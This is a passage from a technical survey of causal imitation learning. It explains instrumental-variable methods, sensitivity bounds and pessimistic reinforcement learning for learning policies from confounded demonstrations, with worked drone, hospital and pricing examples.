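where π_E(s) is the action the demonstrator intends in state s, and each disturbance u affects two actions in a row. The disturbance uₜ₋₁ shifts the action aₜ₋₁, which changes the state sₜ, and it also shifts aₜ.

Other disturbances fit the same pattern. The cost of raw materials can move a price away from what the seller intended, and driver-assistance software can alter a driver's commands. Shao and colleagues add the case of a car that slows down on a small hill.

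Here, the learner aims to recover the intended action. The wind will also push the learner's drone, so a learner that copied the pilot's swerves would swerve twice as much. The problem fails the graphical test for imitability, but Swamy and colleagues can still recover the intended action because they consider only models in which the noise is added to the action.

### A worked example

Suppose the pilot always tries to hold the drone's current direction. Let z be the direction one step ago and u the push from a gust, where positive numbers mean left. The gust turns the drone, so its current direction is x = z + u. The gust is still blowing when the pilot acts, so the recorded action is a = x + u. Let z and u be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability.

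| Earlier direction z | Gust u | Current direction x | Recorded action a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The action is 3 when x is 2, averages 0 when x is 0, and is −3 when x is −2. A clone therefore learns a slope of 1.5, although the pilot's slope is 1. If the clone's drone drifts 10 degrees off course, it turns to 15 degrees off, then 22.5, and reaches 76 after five steps, even in still air.

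Now group the rows by z. When z is 1, both x and a average 1, and when z is −1, both average −1. The gusts cancel within each group, so a comparison of the two groups gives the pilot's slope:

Cov(z, a) / Cov(z, x) = 1

A variable used in this way is called an instrument. The slopes of 1.5 and 1 hold whenever z and u are independent and have equal variance. In general, the clone's slope is 1 + Var(u) / (Var(z) + Var(u)), so it would be 1.09 if the gusts had a tenth of the variance of z.

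The clone predicts the record better than the pilot's true rule does. Its mean squared error is 0.5, while the true rule's is 1 because the rule ignores the gust. A researcher who chose between them by how well they predict new recordings would wrongly choose the clone.

### Why an earlier state can serve as an instrument

The instrument in this example is just an earlier state, which the record already contains. To be valid, it must meet three conditions:

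- It is unrelated to the noise. The drone already had its earlier direction before the gust began.
- It affects the action only through the current state. This fails if the pilot also reacts to the earlier direction, for example by allowing for a turn already under way.
- It is related to the current state. If the drone's direction changed completely at random from one step to the next, there would be nothing to compare.

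When a gust lasts longer, the learner has to use a state from further back.

The estimate also provides a test for hidden noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that the clone's action minus the instrument-based action equals the average noise in that state. In the example, the difference is 1.5x − x = 0.5x. When x is 2, this gives 1, which is the gust in that row of the table. Large differences show where the noise matters most, but an invalid instrument can produce differences too.

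### DoubIL and ResiduIL

The classical method uses two regressions. It predicts x from z, then regresses a on the predicted x. This works for straight-line relationships, but a policy may respond to the state in more complicated ways. The general requirement is

E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0 for every value of sₜ₋₁,

known as a conditional moment restriction. It means that the policy's errors must average zero after each possible earlier state. The clone in the example fails, because its errors after z = 1 are 0 and −1.

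Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms for finding a policy that meets this requirement. DoubIL needs a simulator:

1. Clone the record as usual. The resulting policy is biased, but it reproduces how the pilot and the wind together move the drone.
2. Starting from each recorded state, use this policy and the simulator to generate several possible next states.
3. Train a second policy so that its average action over those generated states is as close as possible to the next action in the record.

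The generated states contain new gusts, which are unrelated to the gust in the recorded action, so averaging over them is important. In the drone example, an ordinary regression of the recorded actions on single generated states would give a slope of 0.5, because the new gusts add noise to the input.

ResiduIL needs only the record. It solves

minimise over π, maximise over f: E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²]

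For any policy, the best f is the policy's average error after each earlier state. The objective is then the mean square of those averages, so minimising it removes every error predictable from the earlier state.

Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, adding noise that carried over from one action to the next. Both algorithms came closer to the demonstrator's intended actions than cloning did. On the lander, their advantage was largest with few demonstrations. On the robots, both algorithms nearly matched the demonstrator's performance once they had enough data.

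They also bound the imitation gap. If each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, then

value of demonstrator − value of learner ≤ c κ ε T²

T is the number of steps, and ε is the root mean square of the errors that the earlier state can still predict. The factor κ is the largest possible ratio of a policy's total error to its predictable error. It is √2 in the drone example and grows as the instrument gets weaker. The constant c measures how much a small shift in the action changes the distribution of the noisy action, and is 1/2 for standard normal noise.

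The bound is loose for long tasks. Over 500 steps, two policies' values can differ by at most 1,000, so the bound gives no information unless cκε is below 0.004.

### When the demonstrator also has private information

Shao and colleagues combine this kind of noise with private information. In their airline-pricing example, operating costs are the noise and the season is the private information. The learner can't see the season, so the best it can do is estimate the intended action from the history hₜ of states and actions:

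π_h(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) | hₜ]

Here uᵒ is the private information. As the opening section explained, a clone that uses history mixes this average with the average noise. Shao and colleagues therefore assume that noise has a limited horizon, so that disturbances k or more steps apart are unrelated. The history up to k steps ago is then an instrument, and the policy has to satisfy

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

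*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a limited horizon. The effects of disturbances such as wind tend to fade, and some hidden quantities become known later, as when an airline eventually learns its operating costs.

The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model that takes the history up to k steps ago and generates what might have happened since. It then trains a policy on the generated histories to satisfy the restriction. A refined version splits the demonstrations into groups and generates histories for each group with a model trained on the other groups. This keeps errors in the first stage from biasing the second.

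The imitation gap is at most

T² (c ε ν + 2δ).

The factor ν plays the same role as κ. The new term δ measures how much of the private information cannot be inferred from the history. If all of it can be inferred, δ is zero and the bound reduces to the one for noise alone. Otherwise, δ remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner has. In the hospital example with two treatments, each record covers a single visit, so the learner has no history from which to infer blood pressure and DML-IL does not help.

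There is another difficulty, which the bound hides inside ν. A policy that can use recent history can satisfy the restriction in more ways. In the drone example, consider

π = x + b(x − z).

The difference x − z is the gust, which averages zero after either value of z, so the restriction holds for every b. The instrument therefore can't distinguish a pilot who holds the current direction (b = 0) from one who adds half of the latest turn (b = 1/2). If the learner considers all such policies, ν is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Someone has to limit how the policy may use the most recent steps.

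### Ticket prices and simulated robots

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a toy version of ticket pricing and on three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each learner had 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. A score of 0 means the learner did as well as a random policy, and 1 means it did as well as the demonstrator would without noise.

In the pricing task, intended actions lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With that much noise, cloning scored close to 0, and giving the clone access to history hardly helped. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but ignored the season, so it scored between cloning and DML-IL. DML-IL did best, scoring 0.62 when the noise had a horizon of 10 steps. At a horizon of 20, it did only about as well as ResiduIL, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about the current season.

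The robots had to travel at a changing target speed that only the demonstrator knew. DML-IL again did best on all three, scoring 0.72 on the Half Cheetah at a horizon of 10. But the researchers had rescaled the robots' recorded positions by the target speed so that a learner could infer the speed from the history. The experiments therefore show that DML-IL can use a clue to the private information when the record contains one, though real records may not.

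The choice of solver also mattered. When Shao and colleagues tried two other instrumental-variable algorithms on the same restriction, one did fairly well at ticket pricing, but both failed on the Ant robot.

### Noise that outlasts the chosen lag

DML-IL requires the noise horizon, k, as an input. Shao and colleagues tested it with k set below the true horizon of 10 steps.

| k given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
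|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The noise at each step is the average of the last ten random draws, so disturbances six steps apart share four draws and have a correlation of 0.4. The Half Cheetah score holds up at k = 6 but drops by half at k = 5, where the correlation is 0.5. Performance on ticket pricing worsens steadily as k decreases. A user who saw only the Half Cheetah results down to k = 6 might conclude that the choice of k hardly matters.

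If k is too large, the instrument stays valid but becomes weaker. Suppose the drone's current direction depends only slightly on the earlier one, so that x = 0.1z + u, where z and u have variance 1. With 1,000 observations, the 95% interval for the pilot's slope is then about ±0.62, compared with ±0.06 when x = z + u. A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from small violations of the first condition. If z and the gust had a correlation of just −0.05, the estimated slope would fall from 1 to 0, however many observations the learner had.

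In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to choose the lag from the data. They first show that DoubIL and ResiduIL do much worse when each disturbance affects three actions in a row instead of two. Their method, C2L, works through the earlier states, starting with the most recent. For each one, it fits a policy using that state as the instrument, then tests whether the leftover part of the action is statistically independent of the state. It keeps the first state that passes.

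Suppose, for example, that the drone's gust began earlier than the learner assumed, so that u equals z three times in four. The instrument then gives a slope of 4/3. The fit ensures that the leftover, a − (4/3)x, averages zero after either value of z. But after z = 1 the leftover is 1/3 three times in four and −1 otherwise, while after z = −1 the signs are reversed. The leftover therefore depends on z, so z isn't a valid instrument.

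If every relationship were linear and all the noise were normally distributed, the test would be useless, because a leftover uncorrelated with z would also be independent of it, and every earlier state would pass, valid or not. Zeng and colleagues prove that the test works with unlimited data in linear models when some of the noise isn't normal, and in nonlinear models under a further technical condition. In simulations with noise lasting three to seven steps, C2L eventually picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time, and about 90% of the time on the two walking robots. It also learned better policies than DoubIL and ResiduIL, which always use the previous state.

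Shao and colleagues say that k generally can't be verified from data, and C2L only partly solves this problem. Its test assumes that the demonstrator has no private information. If airline staff respond to a season that lasts for months, earlier states will be related to later actions whatever lag the learner chooses. With few demonstrations, the test may also miss a dependence and stop at too short a lag. It would be sensible to combine the test with knowledge of how long the disturbance could plausibly last.

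The additive noise assumption is harder to relax. Without it, the data usually give only a range for the intended action. The assumption suits wind and costs reasonably well. Swamy and colleagues also list treatment in intensive care among their examples, but Shao and colleagues warn that noise in healthcare typically isn't additive. It's unclear what it would mean to add noise to a choice between two treatments.

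### Noisy measurements of what the demonstrator knew

Sometimes the learner has an imperfect measurement of the hidden variable. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) treats this measurement and the previous state as proxies, meaning recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. Its method, CausIL, estimates what the demonstrator would do if someone intervened to set the current state without changing the hidden variable.

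Suppose 30% of patients have high lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and doctors step up treatment exactly when lactate is high. The learner has lactate readings of unknown accuracy, and 41% of all patients have a high reading. The learner can take the patients who currently have a particular set of vital signs and divide them by their condition an hour ago.

| An hour ago | High lactate reading | Doctors stepped up treatment |
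|---|---|---|
| Stable | 48% | 40% |
| Unstable | 76% | 80% |

Between the two rows, high readings rise by 28 points and treatment by 40. Extending that line down to the overall figure of 41% gives 40% − 7 × 40/28 = 30%. The learner has recovered how often doctors would step up treatment if every patient had these vital signs, without knowing how accurate the readings are. This works only if the errors in the readings don't depend on the vital signs, and the earlier vital signs affect treatment only through the current ones and lactate.

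CausIL then chooses the most common action, which here is to leave treatment unchanged. This target doesn't depend on the measurement errors, so it stays the same if the policy moves to a hospital with different equipment. Bo and Ghassami tested the method on real vital signs from intensive care with simulated treatment decisions. When they changed the mix of patients or the measurement errors between training and testing, CausIL matched the simulated doctors better than cloning did.

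But averaging over all patients discards useful information. If the two rows are equally large, doctors stepped up treatment for 60% of the patients with these vital signs. A clone that always steps up treatment would agree with them 60% of the time, while CausIL would agree only 40% of the time. Nobody sets a patient's vital signs from outside, so they are evidence about lactate. Averaging out the wind makes sense because the pilot didn't use it, but the doctors based their decisions on lactate. Bo and Ghassami accept that measurements usually help a clone when nothing changes between training and use, so the case for CausIL depends on expecting a change.

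### From the intended policy to the reward

If the instrument is valid, the learner obtains the policy the demonstrator intended and can apply IRL to that policy instead of the recorded actions. Suppose the learner assumes that the drone pilot wants to minimise (a − θx)², with θ unknown. It would infer θ = 1.5 from the recorded actions and conclude that the pilot likes to exaggerate every turn, but it would infer θ = 1 from the intended policy and conclude that the pilot likes to hold course.

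The learner still has to include the noise when it predicts what each intended action leads to. A pilot who keeps well away from trees on a windy day may only be allowing for gusts. If the learner's model leaves out gusts, the same behaviour looks like a strong dislike of trees. Even with the noise included, different rewards can still explain the same behaviour.

DoubIL, ResiduIL, DML-IL and C2L all stop at the policy. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* does use objectives from IRL, but without instruments.

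Private information that the history doesn't reveal still distorts the inferred reward. In the hospital with two treatments, the doctors' choices contain no noise to remove, so using an instrument would not change the inferred advantage of treatment B.

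## Bounding rewards and policy values when they cannot be identified

When private information affects the outcome and the record contains no usable instrument, even unlimited data may not determine how well an action works, though it can still rule out some answers.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who look alike to the learner. The doctors gave treatment B to 750 patients, of whom 600 (80%) recovered, and treatment A to the other 250, of whom 125 (50%) recovered. The records don't show how the patients on A would have done on B. If all 1,000 had received B, the number who recovered would have been between 600, if none of those 250 recovered, and 850, if all of them did. B's success rate across all 1,000 patients is therefore between 60% and 85%.

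The same reasoning works for any reward scaled from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator takes action a with probability p, then

p × E[y | a] ≤ E[y | do(a)] ≤ p × E[y | a] + (1 − p).

Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They require no assumption about what the doctors knew or wanted, whereas the bounds on the stakes given earlier rely on the demonstrator having chosen well. However, the interval is always 1 − p wide, no matter how many records the learner has.

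Such bounds can never show that one action is better than another. B's lower bound is at most the share of patients who got B, and A's upper bound is at least the share who didn't get A, so the two intervals always overlap or touch. In the hospital, A's success rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%, which includes B's whole range. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call these bounds too conservative for choosing between actions.

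### Limiting the influence of private information

To get narrower bounds, the learner has to assume something about the demonstrator. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far a hidden variable u can shift the odds of an action. Let e be the recorded propensity and e(u) the true propensity for someone with hidden value u. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] ÷ [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Λ.

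The sensitivity parameter Λ (many papers write Γ) is 1 if nothing relevant is hidden. In the hospital, the recorded odds of getting B are 750 to 250, or 3. With Λ = 2, the true odds lie between 1.5 and 6 for every patient, so the true propensity lies between 0.6 and 0.857.

This limits how many patients would fail to recover on B. The record contains 150 patients who got B and did not recover. If patients who would fail on B had a 60% chance of getting it, there must be 150/0.6 = 250 of them in the hospital, and B's success rate is 75%. If they had an 85.7% chance, there are only 150/0.857 = 175, and the success rate is 82.5%. In both cases, the patients who would recover on B also have chances of getting B within the allowed range, so the interval runs from 75% to 82.5%.

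| Λ | Success rate if everyone got B | Success rate if everyone got A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% to 82.5% | 31.3% to 68.8% |
| 2.5 | 72.5% to 83% | 27.5% to 72.5% |
| 4 | 65% to 83.8% | 21.9% to 78.1% |
| No limit | 60% to 85% | 12.5% to 87.5% |

Up to Λ = 2.5, B is at least as good as A, whatever the hidden information is. The intervals meet at 2.5 because the record is then consistent with a hospital where the two treatments are equally good. In that hospital, 275 patients would not recover on either treatment and 725 would recover on both. The doctors gave B to 55% of the first group and 83% of the second, perhaps because B is hard on very sick patients. That difference alone makes B's recovery rate look 30 percentage points higher than A's.

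### Experts who act on what they know

The model allows the hidden variable to influence the demonstrator's choices but not to determine them completely. In the hospital example, A works only for patients with low blood pressure, B works only for the rest, and the doctors always choose correctly. The true propensity of B is therefore 0 for patients with low blood pressure and 1 for the rest, which violates the model for every finite Λ.

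In that hospital, 750 of 1,000 patients get B and all of them recover. Any finite Λ implies that every kind of patient sometimes gets B, so a large record with no failures would mean that B never fails. The interval therefore shrinks to exactly 100% for any finite Λ, although the true success rate is 75%. The assumption-free bounds, 75% to 100%, contain the true rate.

The model would cover this case if the doctors occasionally made mistakes, but only with a large Λ. If they followed the blood pressure nine times in ten, Λ would have to be 21. The interval for B would then run from 75% to 97.4%, compared with 67.5% to 97.5% with no limit. So a sensitivity model is least useful when the demonstrators are experts who use private information well, who are also the ones most worth imitating.

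The analyst has to choose Λ because the data can't reveal it. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) reviews a common approach, which is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and measure how much the odds of treatment change. In the paper's hormone therapy data, the odds changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 for most variables, but by more for age. An analyst who thinks no unrecorded variable matters as much as age might set Λ at about 1.2.

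Kallus and Zhou also suggest training policies with several values of Λ and calculating how each would perform if the true value were larger or smaller. In the hormone data, a policy trained at 1.05 could do a lot of harm if the true value were 1.1 or 1.2. One trained at 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the true value was lower. Researchers can also report the value of Λ at which the conclusion changes, such as 2.5 in the example, much like the robustness value in regression. Neither method would help with the blood pressure case, where the missing variable matters more than anything in the record.

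### Choosing a policy by its worst case

A learner can use the bounds to choose a policy. Kallus and Zhou start from a baseline π₀, such as the current standard of care, and look for the policy whose worst-case shortfall against it is smallest:

minimise over π, maximise over the allowed propensities: value of π₀ − value of π

Keeping the baseline gives a shortfall of zero, so the solution's shortfall can't be positive. If the hidden influence stays within the limit Λ, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the record grows.

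Suppose A is the standard treatment in the hospital with 725 recoveries. At Λ = 2, switching everyone to B gains at least 75 − 68.75 = 6.25 percentage points, so the learner switches. At Λ = 3, B's rate could be as low as 70% and A's as high as 75%, so the learner keeps A. If B were the standard treatment, the learner would keep B, because the method falls back on existing practice when the evidence is too weak.

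The tightness of the bounds also matters. Kallus and Zhou weight each recorded patient by the inverse of a possible true propensity and rescale the weights, but they don't require the weights to imply the right number of patients. At Λ = 2 their formula gives 73.7% as both B's worst case and A's best case, so the guaranteed gain disappears. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a formula for the narrowest interval the model allows, which is the one in the table above. They also optimise the worst-case value instead of the shortfall against a baseline. At Λ = 3 a learner using this criterion chooses B whatever the standard treatment is, because B's worst case is 70% and A's is 25%.

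They compared the approaches in simulations, giving both robust methods the true value of Λ. The table shows the improvement over a policy that picks treatments at random.

| True Λ | Better of two methods that ignore hidden variables | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

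Caution gives slightly worse results when the hidden influence is weak, but better results when it is strong. A real learner wouldn't know the true Λ, but in another simulation, where the true value was 7, the method of Hess and colleagues still beat the standard one when they set Λ to 100.

They also used data from a randomised stroke trial with four treatments. To create hidden confounding, they removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method worked best at Λ = 24. If the four treatments were about equally common, removing these patients changed the treatment odds by a factor of only about 2, so the best-performing Λ may be a poor measure of the amount of hidden confounding.

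The hormone data provide a more realistic test. In the Women's Health Initiative, an observational study suggested that hormone therapy after menopause cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%, but the parallel trial had to stop early because heart disease rose. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from the observational study and evaluated them on the trial data. Their outcome was blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treatment, whose size they varied. With a moderate bonus, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better for some values of Λ. When the bonus was so large that nearly everyone benefited, the robust method treated too few people and did worse than a standard one. When treatment had almost no benefit, the robust method avoided harm.

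### How uncertainty compounds over many decisions

In the hospital with 725 recoveries, each recorded patient on B stands for 1/0.75, or 1.33, patients if nothing is hidden. With Λ = 2, this weight could be anywhere from 1.17 to 1.67. The usual method for evaluating a new policy over several decisions multiplies such weights together. After ten decisions, the true weight of one patient's record could be from a quarter to nine times the calculated weight, and after thirty, from a fiftieth to 800 times.

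Namkoong and colleagues show that even weak confounding at every decision can bias an evaluation by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They therefore study cases where the demonstrator uses private information only once. In sepsis care, for example, an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the first dose of antibiotics, but a trained team then follows standard protocols based on recorded signs. When hidden information affected only the first decision, their bounds were informative in simulations of sepsis care and of treatment for autistic children.

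The bounds depend heavily on whether the hidden variable changes between steps. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) derives bounds for hidden variables drawn afresh each period, and finds that knowing how the environment works tightens them. When the hidden variable persists, as a chronic illness would, existing methods give extremely conservative bounds. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give sharp bounds for tasks that go on indefinitely. Checking whether one candidate explanation fits the data is easy, but finding the most extreme one that fits is a hard optimisation problem, so they approximate the solution.

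Hess and colleagues mention two other lines of work on sequences. Kausik and others developed computationally efficient ways to evaluate policies from confounded records. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method handles Markov decision processes, but its bounds aren't sharp when there are more than two actions.

### When no policy is sure to match the demonstrator

Causal IRL with a known diagram can guarantee a match when the diagram permits it. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study what remains possible when a new hidden variable at each step can influence the action, the reward and the next state. The learner sees states and actions but not rewards, though it may know something about the reward's form.

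They prove that if every combination of state, action and reward occurs in the demonstrations, some environment fits the data in which every policy open to the learner earns less than the demonstrator. For a single decision, the proof takes one step. Give each action the lowest value that the assumption-free bounds allow, which is P(a) E[y | a]. Then

learner's reward = Σ π(a) P(a) E[y | a] < Σ P(a) E[y | a] = demonstrator's reward,

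because each π(a) is at most 1 and they can't all equal 1.

In the hospital, the doctors cured 72.5% of patients. In the worst case, always giving B cures 60%, always giving A cures 12.5%, and a mixture falls in between. This happens if every patient who recovered would not have recovered on the other treatment. A limit on the hidden influence can restore the guarantee. With Λ = 2, always giving B cures at least 75%, which is more than the doctors cured.

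For longer tasks, Ruan and colleagues work backwards from the last decision. At each earlier step, the worst environment also makes the learner's actions lead to bad states as often as the data allow. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 75% of the time, and it leads to a state worth 0.8 in 60% of those cases and a state worth 0.2 in the rest. The learner is guaranteed to reach the better state only 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of the time, so the action's guaranteed future value is 0.47, compared with 0.56 in the recorded data.

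A guarantee is sometimes possible if the hidden variable affects only rewards or only transitions. When it affects only rewards, the learner knows where its actions lead and solves

minimise over π, maximise over r: Σ r(s, a) P(a | s) [ρ(s) − π(a | s) ρ_π(s)].

Here ρ(s) and ρ_π(s) are the demonstrator's and the learner's occupancy measures for state s, and r is the average reward in the demonstrations. If the solution is zero or less, the learner is guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrator.

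One of the paper's small examples shows how that can happen. It has two states, and nearly all the reward comes from taking action 1 in state 0. A learner that always takes action 1 there earns at least 0.50 per visit, the same as the demonstrator. In state 1, it can take the action that leads back to state 0 more often. In the long run, it spends 57% of its time in state 0, compared with 53% for the demonstrator, so it earns more even in the worst case.

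This works only if the learner knows roughly where the reward is. If any reward between 0 and 1 were possible, and the demonstrator used at least two actions in every state, the learner could eliminate the worst-case gap only by visiting every state at least twice as often as the demonstrator did. That's impossible, so the gap would always be positive.

The algorithm for this case, CAIL-R, adapts GAIL by multiplying the learner's part of the classifier's signal by the demonstrator's propensity, P(a | s). Because the classifier can represent almost any reward, the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the algorithm, so experiments have to show whether CAIL-R works.

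CAIL-T handles hidden influences on transitions. In each round, it simulates the learner's policy in a pessimistic environment, where every next state gets its lowest allowed probability and the state with the lowest value also gets the remaining probability. It then trains the classifier and the policy on these simulated runs.

Ruan and colleagues tested the theory in three settings:

- They generated 1,000 random models with two states, two actions and hidden influences on both rewards and transitions. The learners fell short of the demonstrator every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper specifies its one printed example only by recorded frequencies, which don't determine how a new policy would do. The shortfall there seems to be a worst case and not a typical one.
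- In a driving simulation, the demonstrator knew about conditions such as a slippery road, and these also affected the reward. The learner saw only the speeds of its own car and the one in front, and the distance between them. CAIL-R consistently earned more than cloning and ordinary GAIL.
- For the medical test, they used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and simulated the results of a decision to treat or not. The hidden variable affected both the treatment and the patient's next state. CAIL-T scored highest, while cloning and standard IRL fell short of the doctors.

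The driving and medical results show that pessimism can improve a policy, but not that the learner had a guarantee, which would require the calculated gap to be zero or less.

### Pessimistic and optimistic values in deep learning

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the same bounds into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Unlike the imitation methods, theirs needs recorded rewards. Its lower bound on the value of action a in state s is

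Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × [recorded reward + γ × expected value of the next state] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [lowest reward + γ × value of the worst state].

Each recorded step updates the estimate for every action. For the action the demonstrator took, the update uses the recorded reward and next state. For the other actions, it uses the lowest possible reward and the worst next state found by sampling.

In Pong, Li and colleagues hid the opponent's side of the screen from the learner. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the record than they are. Ordinary DQNs trained on this record failed to learn an effective policy. The pessimistic version, Causal DQN, learned to place the ball in the corners, where the game's built-in opponent can't return it, and scored about as well as the demonstrator. It beat the standard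 DQNs in all twelve Atari games tested with parts of the screen hidden.

In a long task, the bound can be almost useless as an estimate of value. Suppose the recorded reward is always 1, the demonstrator takes the action 75% of the time, γ is 0.99 and the worst state has value 0. The value computed from the recorded rewards is 100, but the lower bound is 0.75 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.99), or about 2.9. A learner can still do well with such a bound, because it chooses actions only by their ranking. The Atari results are therefore good evidence for the policies but not for the accuracy of the guaranteed scores.

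Upper bounds are useful to a learner that can also practise in the real environment. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces the lowest reward and worst state with the highest reward and best state, which gives an optimistic value Φ(s) for each state. During practice, the learner receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Extra rewards of this form steer exploration towards promising states without changing which policies are best.

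The method is for robots with continuous movements, where the probability of any exact action is zero. Juliani and colleagues therefore use several approximations, such as averaging over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking the best one, so Φ may no longer be a true upper bound. An error in Φ can slow learning but can't make a bad policy optimal, so using doubtful data this way is safer than choosing a policy from the record alone. In simulated tasks where the learner lacked some of the demonstrator's sensors, the method did better than practice without extra rewards and practice with extra rewards from methods that ignore hidden variables.

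### Replacing an interval with a number

Sometimes the record contains proxies for the hidden variable that can identify a success rate exactly. The calculation is like the one CausIL uses for doctors' choices, but corrects the outcome instead.

This example uses the version of the hospital where 275 patients would not recover on either treatment. A lab test of unknown accuracy flags 36.5% of all patients as severely ill. The record also shows who arrived by ambulance.

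| Patients on B | Flagged by the test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived by ambulance | 44% | 60% |
| Arrived some other way | 26% | 90% |

From the second row to the first, the share flagged rises by 18 points and recovery falls by 30. The hospital-wide share is 36.5%, which is 10.5 points above the second row's, so the straight line through the two rows gives a recovery rate of 90% − 10.5 × 30/18 = 72.5%. This is B's true success rate. By comparison, 80% of the patients on B recovered, and the assumption-free bounds run from 60% to 85%.

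The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The test result must depend only on severity, not on the treatment or how the patient arrived. The way a patient arrived can affect recovery only through severity. The two groups must also differ in how often the test flags them, since otherwise there is no line to extend. With more than two levels of severity, a yes-or-no test generally wouldn't be enough. Proxies replace an assumption about the strength of the hidden influence with assumptions about which variables affect each other, and neither kind of assumption can be fully verified from the record.

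*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies this idea to sequences of decisions. It uses recorded states, actions and rewards as proxies for a hidden context, under a condition that plays the same role as the difference between the two rows above. It then puts the corrected average reward into the Bellman equation and learns a policy that uses only the recorded state. Its model of what happens next still averages over the contexts in which the demonstrator chose each action. If the context also affects the next state, the learner may predict later states incorrectly even though its immediate reward is correct.

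## Learning from a demonstrator who sees more

Engineers often choose a demonstrator that has more information than the learner will. To teach a robot to find its way with a camera, for example, they may write a program that reads the building's map and gives the next step on the shortest path. Papers on this kind of training call the program a teacher. It can easily label any number of examples, but it uses a map that the robot won't have.

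Engineers who control the teacher can ask it what it would do in new situations, train the learner partly on rewards, or change the teacher itself. They couldn't do these things with only a hospital's old records.

### Copying an average

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly copying a teacher can go in a problem called poisoned doors. An agent faces N doors. The first is locked with a fixed code that the agent doesn't know, and opening it gives a reward of 1. The others are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it at once.

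A clone can't tell the unlocked doors apart, so it learns to open each of them equally often. On average it earns

−2 × (N − 3) / (N − 1),

which is −0.67 with four doors and −1.56 with ten. The best policy without the teacher's knowledge is to learn the code and always earn 1. Even an agent that enters wrong codes forever earns 0, so the clone does worse than that whenever there are more than three doors, although every action it copied was perfect. With four doors, the imitation gap is 2.67, of which only 1 is unavoidable.

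The average comes from the loss function. For an observation o, cloning minimises −Σ p(a | o) log π(a | o), where p(a | o) is the teacher's average probability of action a over all the states that look like o. The minimum is at π = p. This works well if every action the teacher takes in any of those states is acceptable in all of them. Here, the safe action has probability zero because a teacher that knows the good door never needs the lock.

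Averaging can also produce behaviour that makes no sense in any state. In another of the paper's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. The teacher walks straight to the goal, which is on the left half the time, so the clone moves left or right at random until it can see one of the ends. If each end is 10 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead, the clone takes 91 steps on average. An agent that picks a direction and turns back if it was wrong takes 19 on average, and the teacher takes 10.

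Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version by varying how far the teacher could see. Clones did almost as well as possible when the teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. But the widest differences in how far the teacher and clone could see didn't always produce the worst clones.

### Actions the demonstrator never needed

A learner often has to gather information that the demonstrator already has, so the demonstrations never show how to gather it. In the Tiger problem, a demonstrator that already knew where the tiger was would never listen for it. A learner that copied this demonstrator would open a door at random and earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average. Asking the demonstrator for more advice wouldn't help, because the advice would always be to open the safe door.

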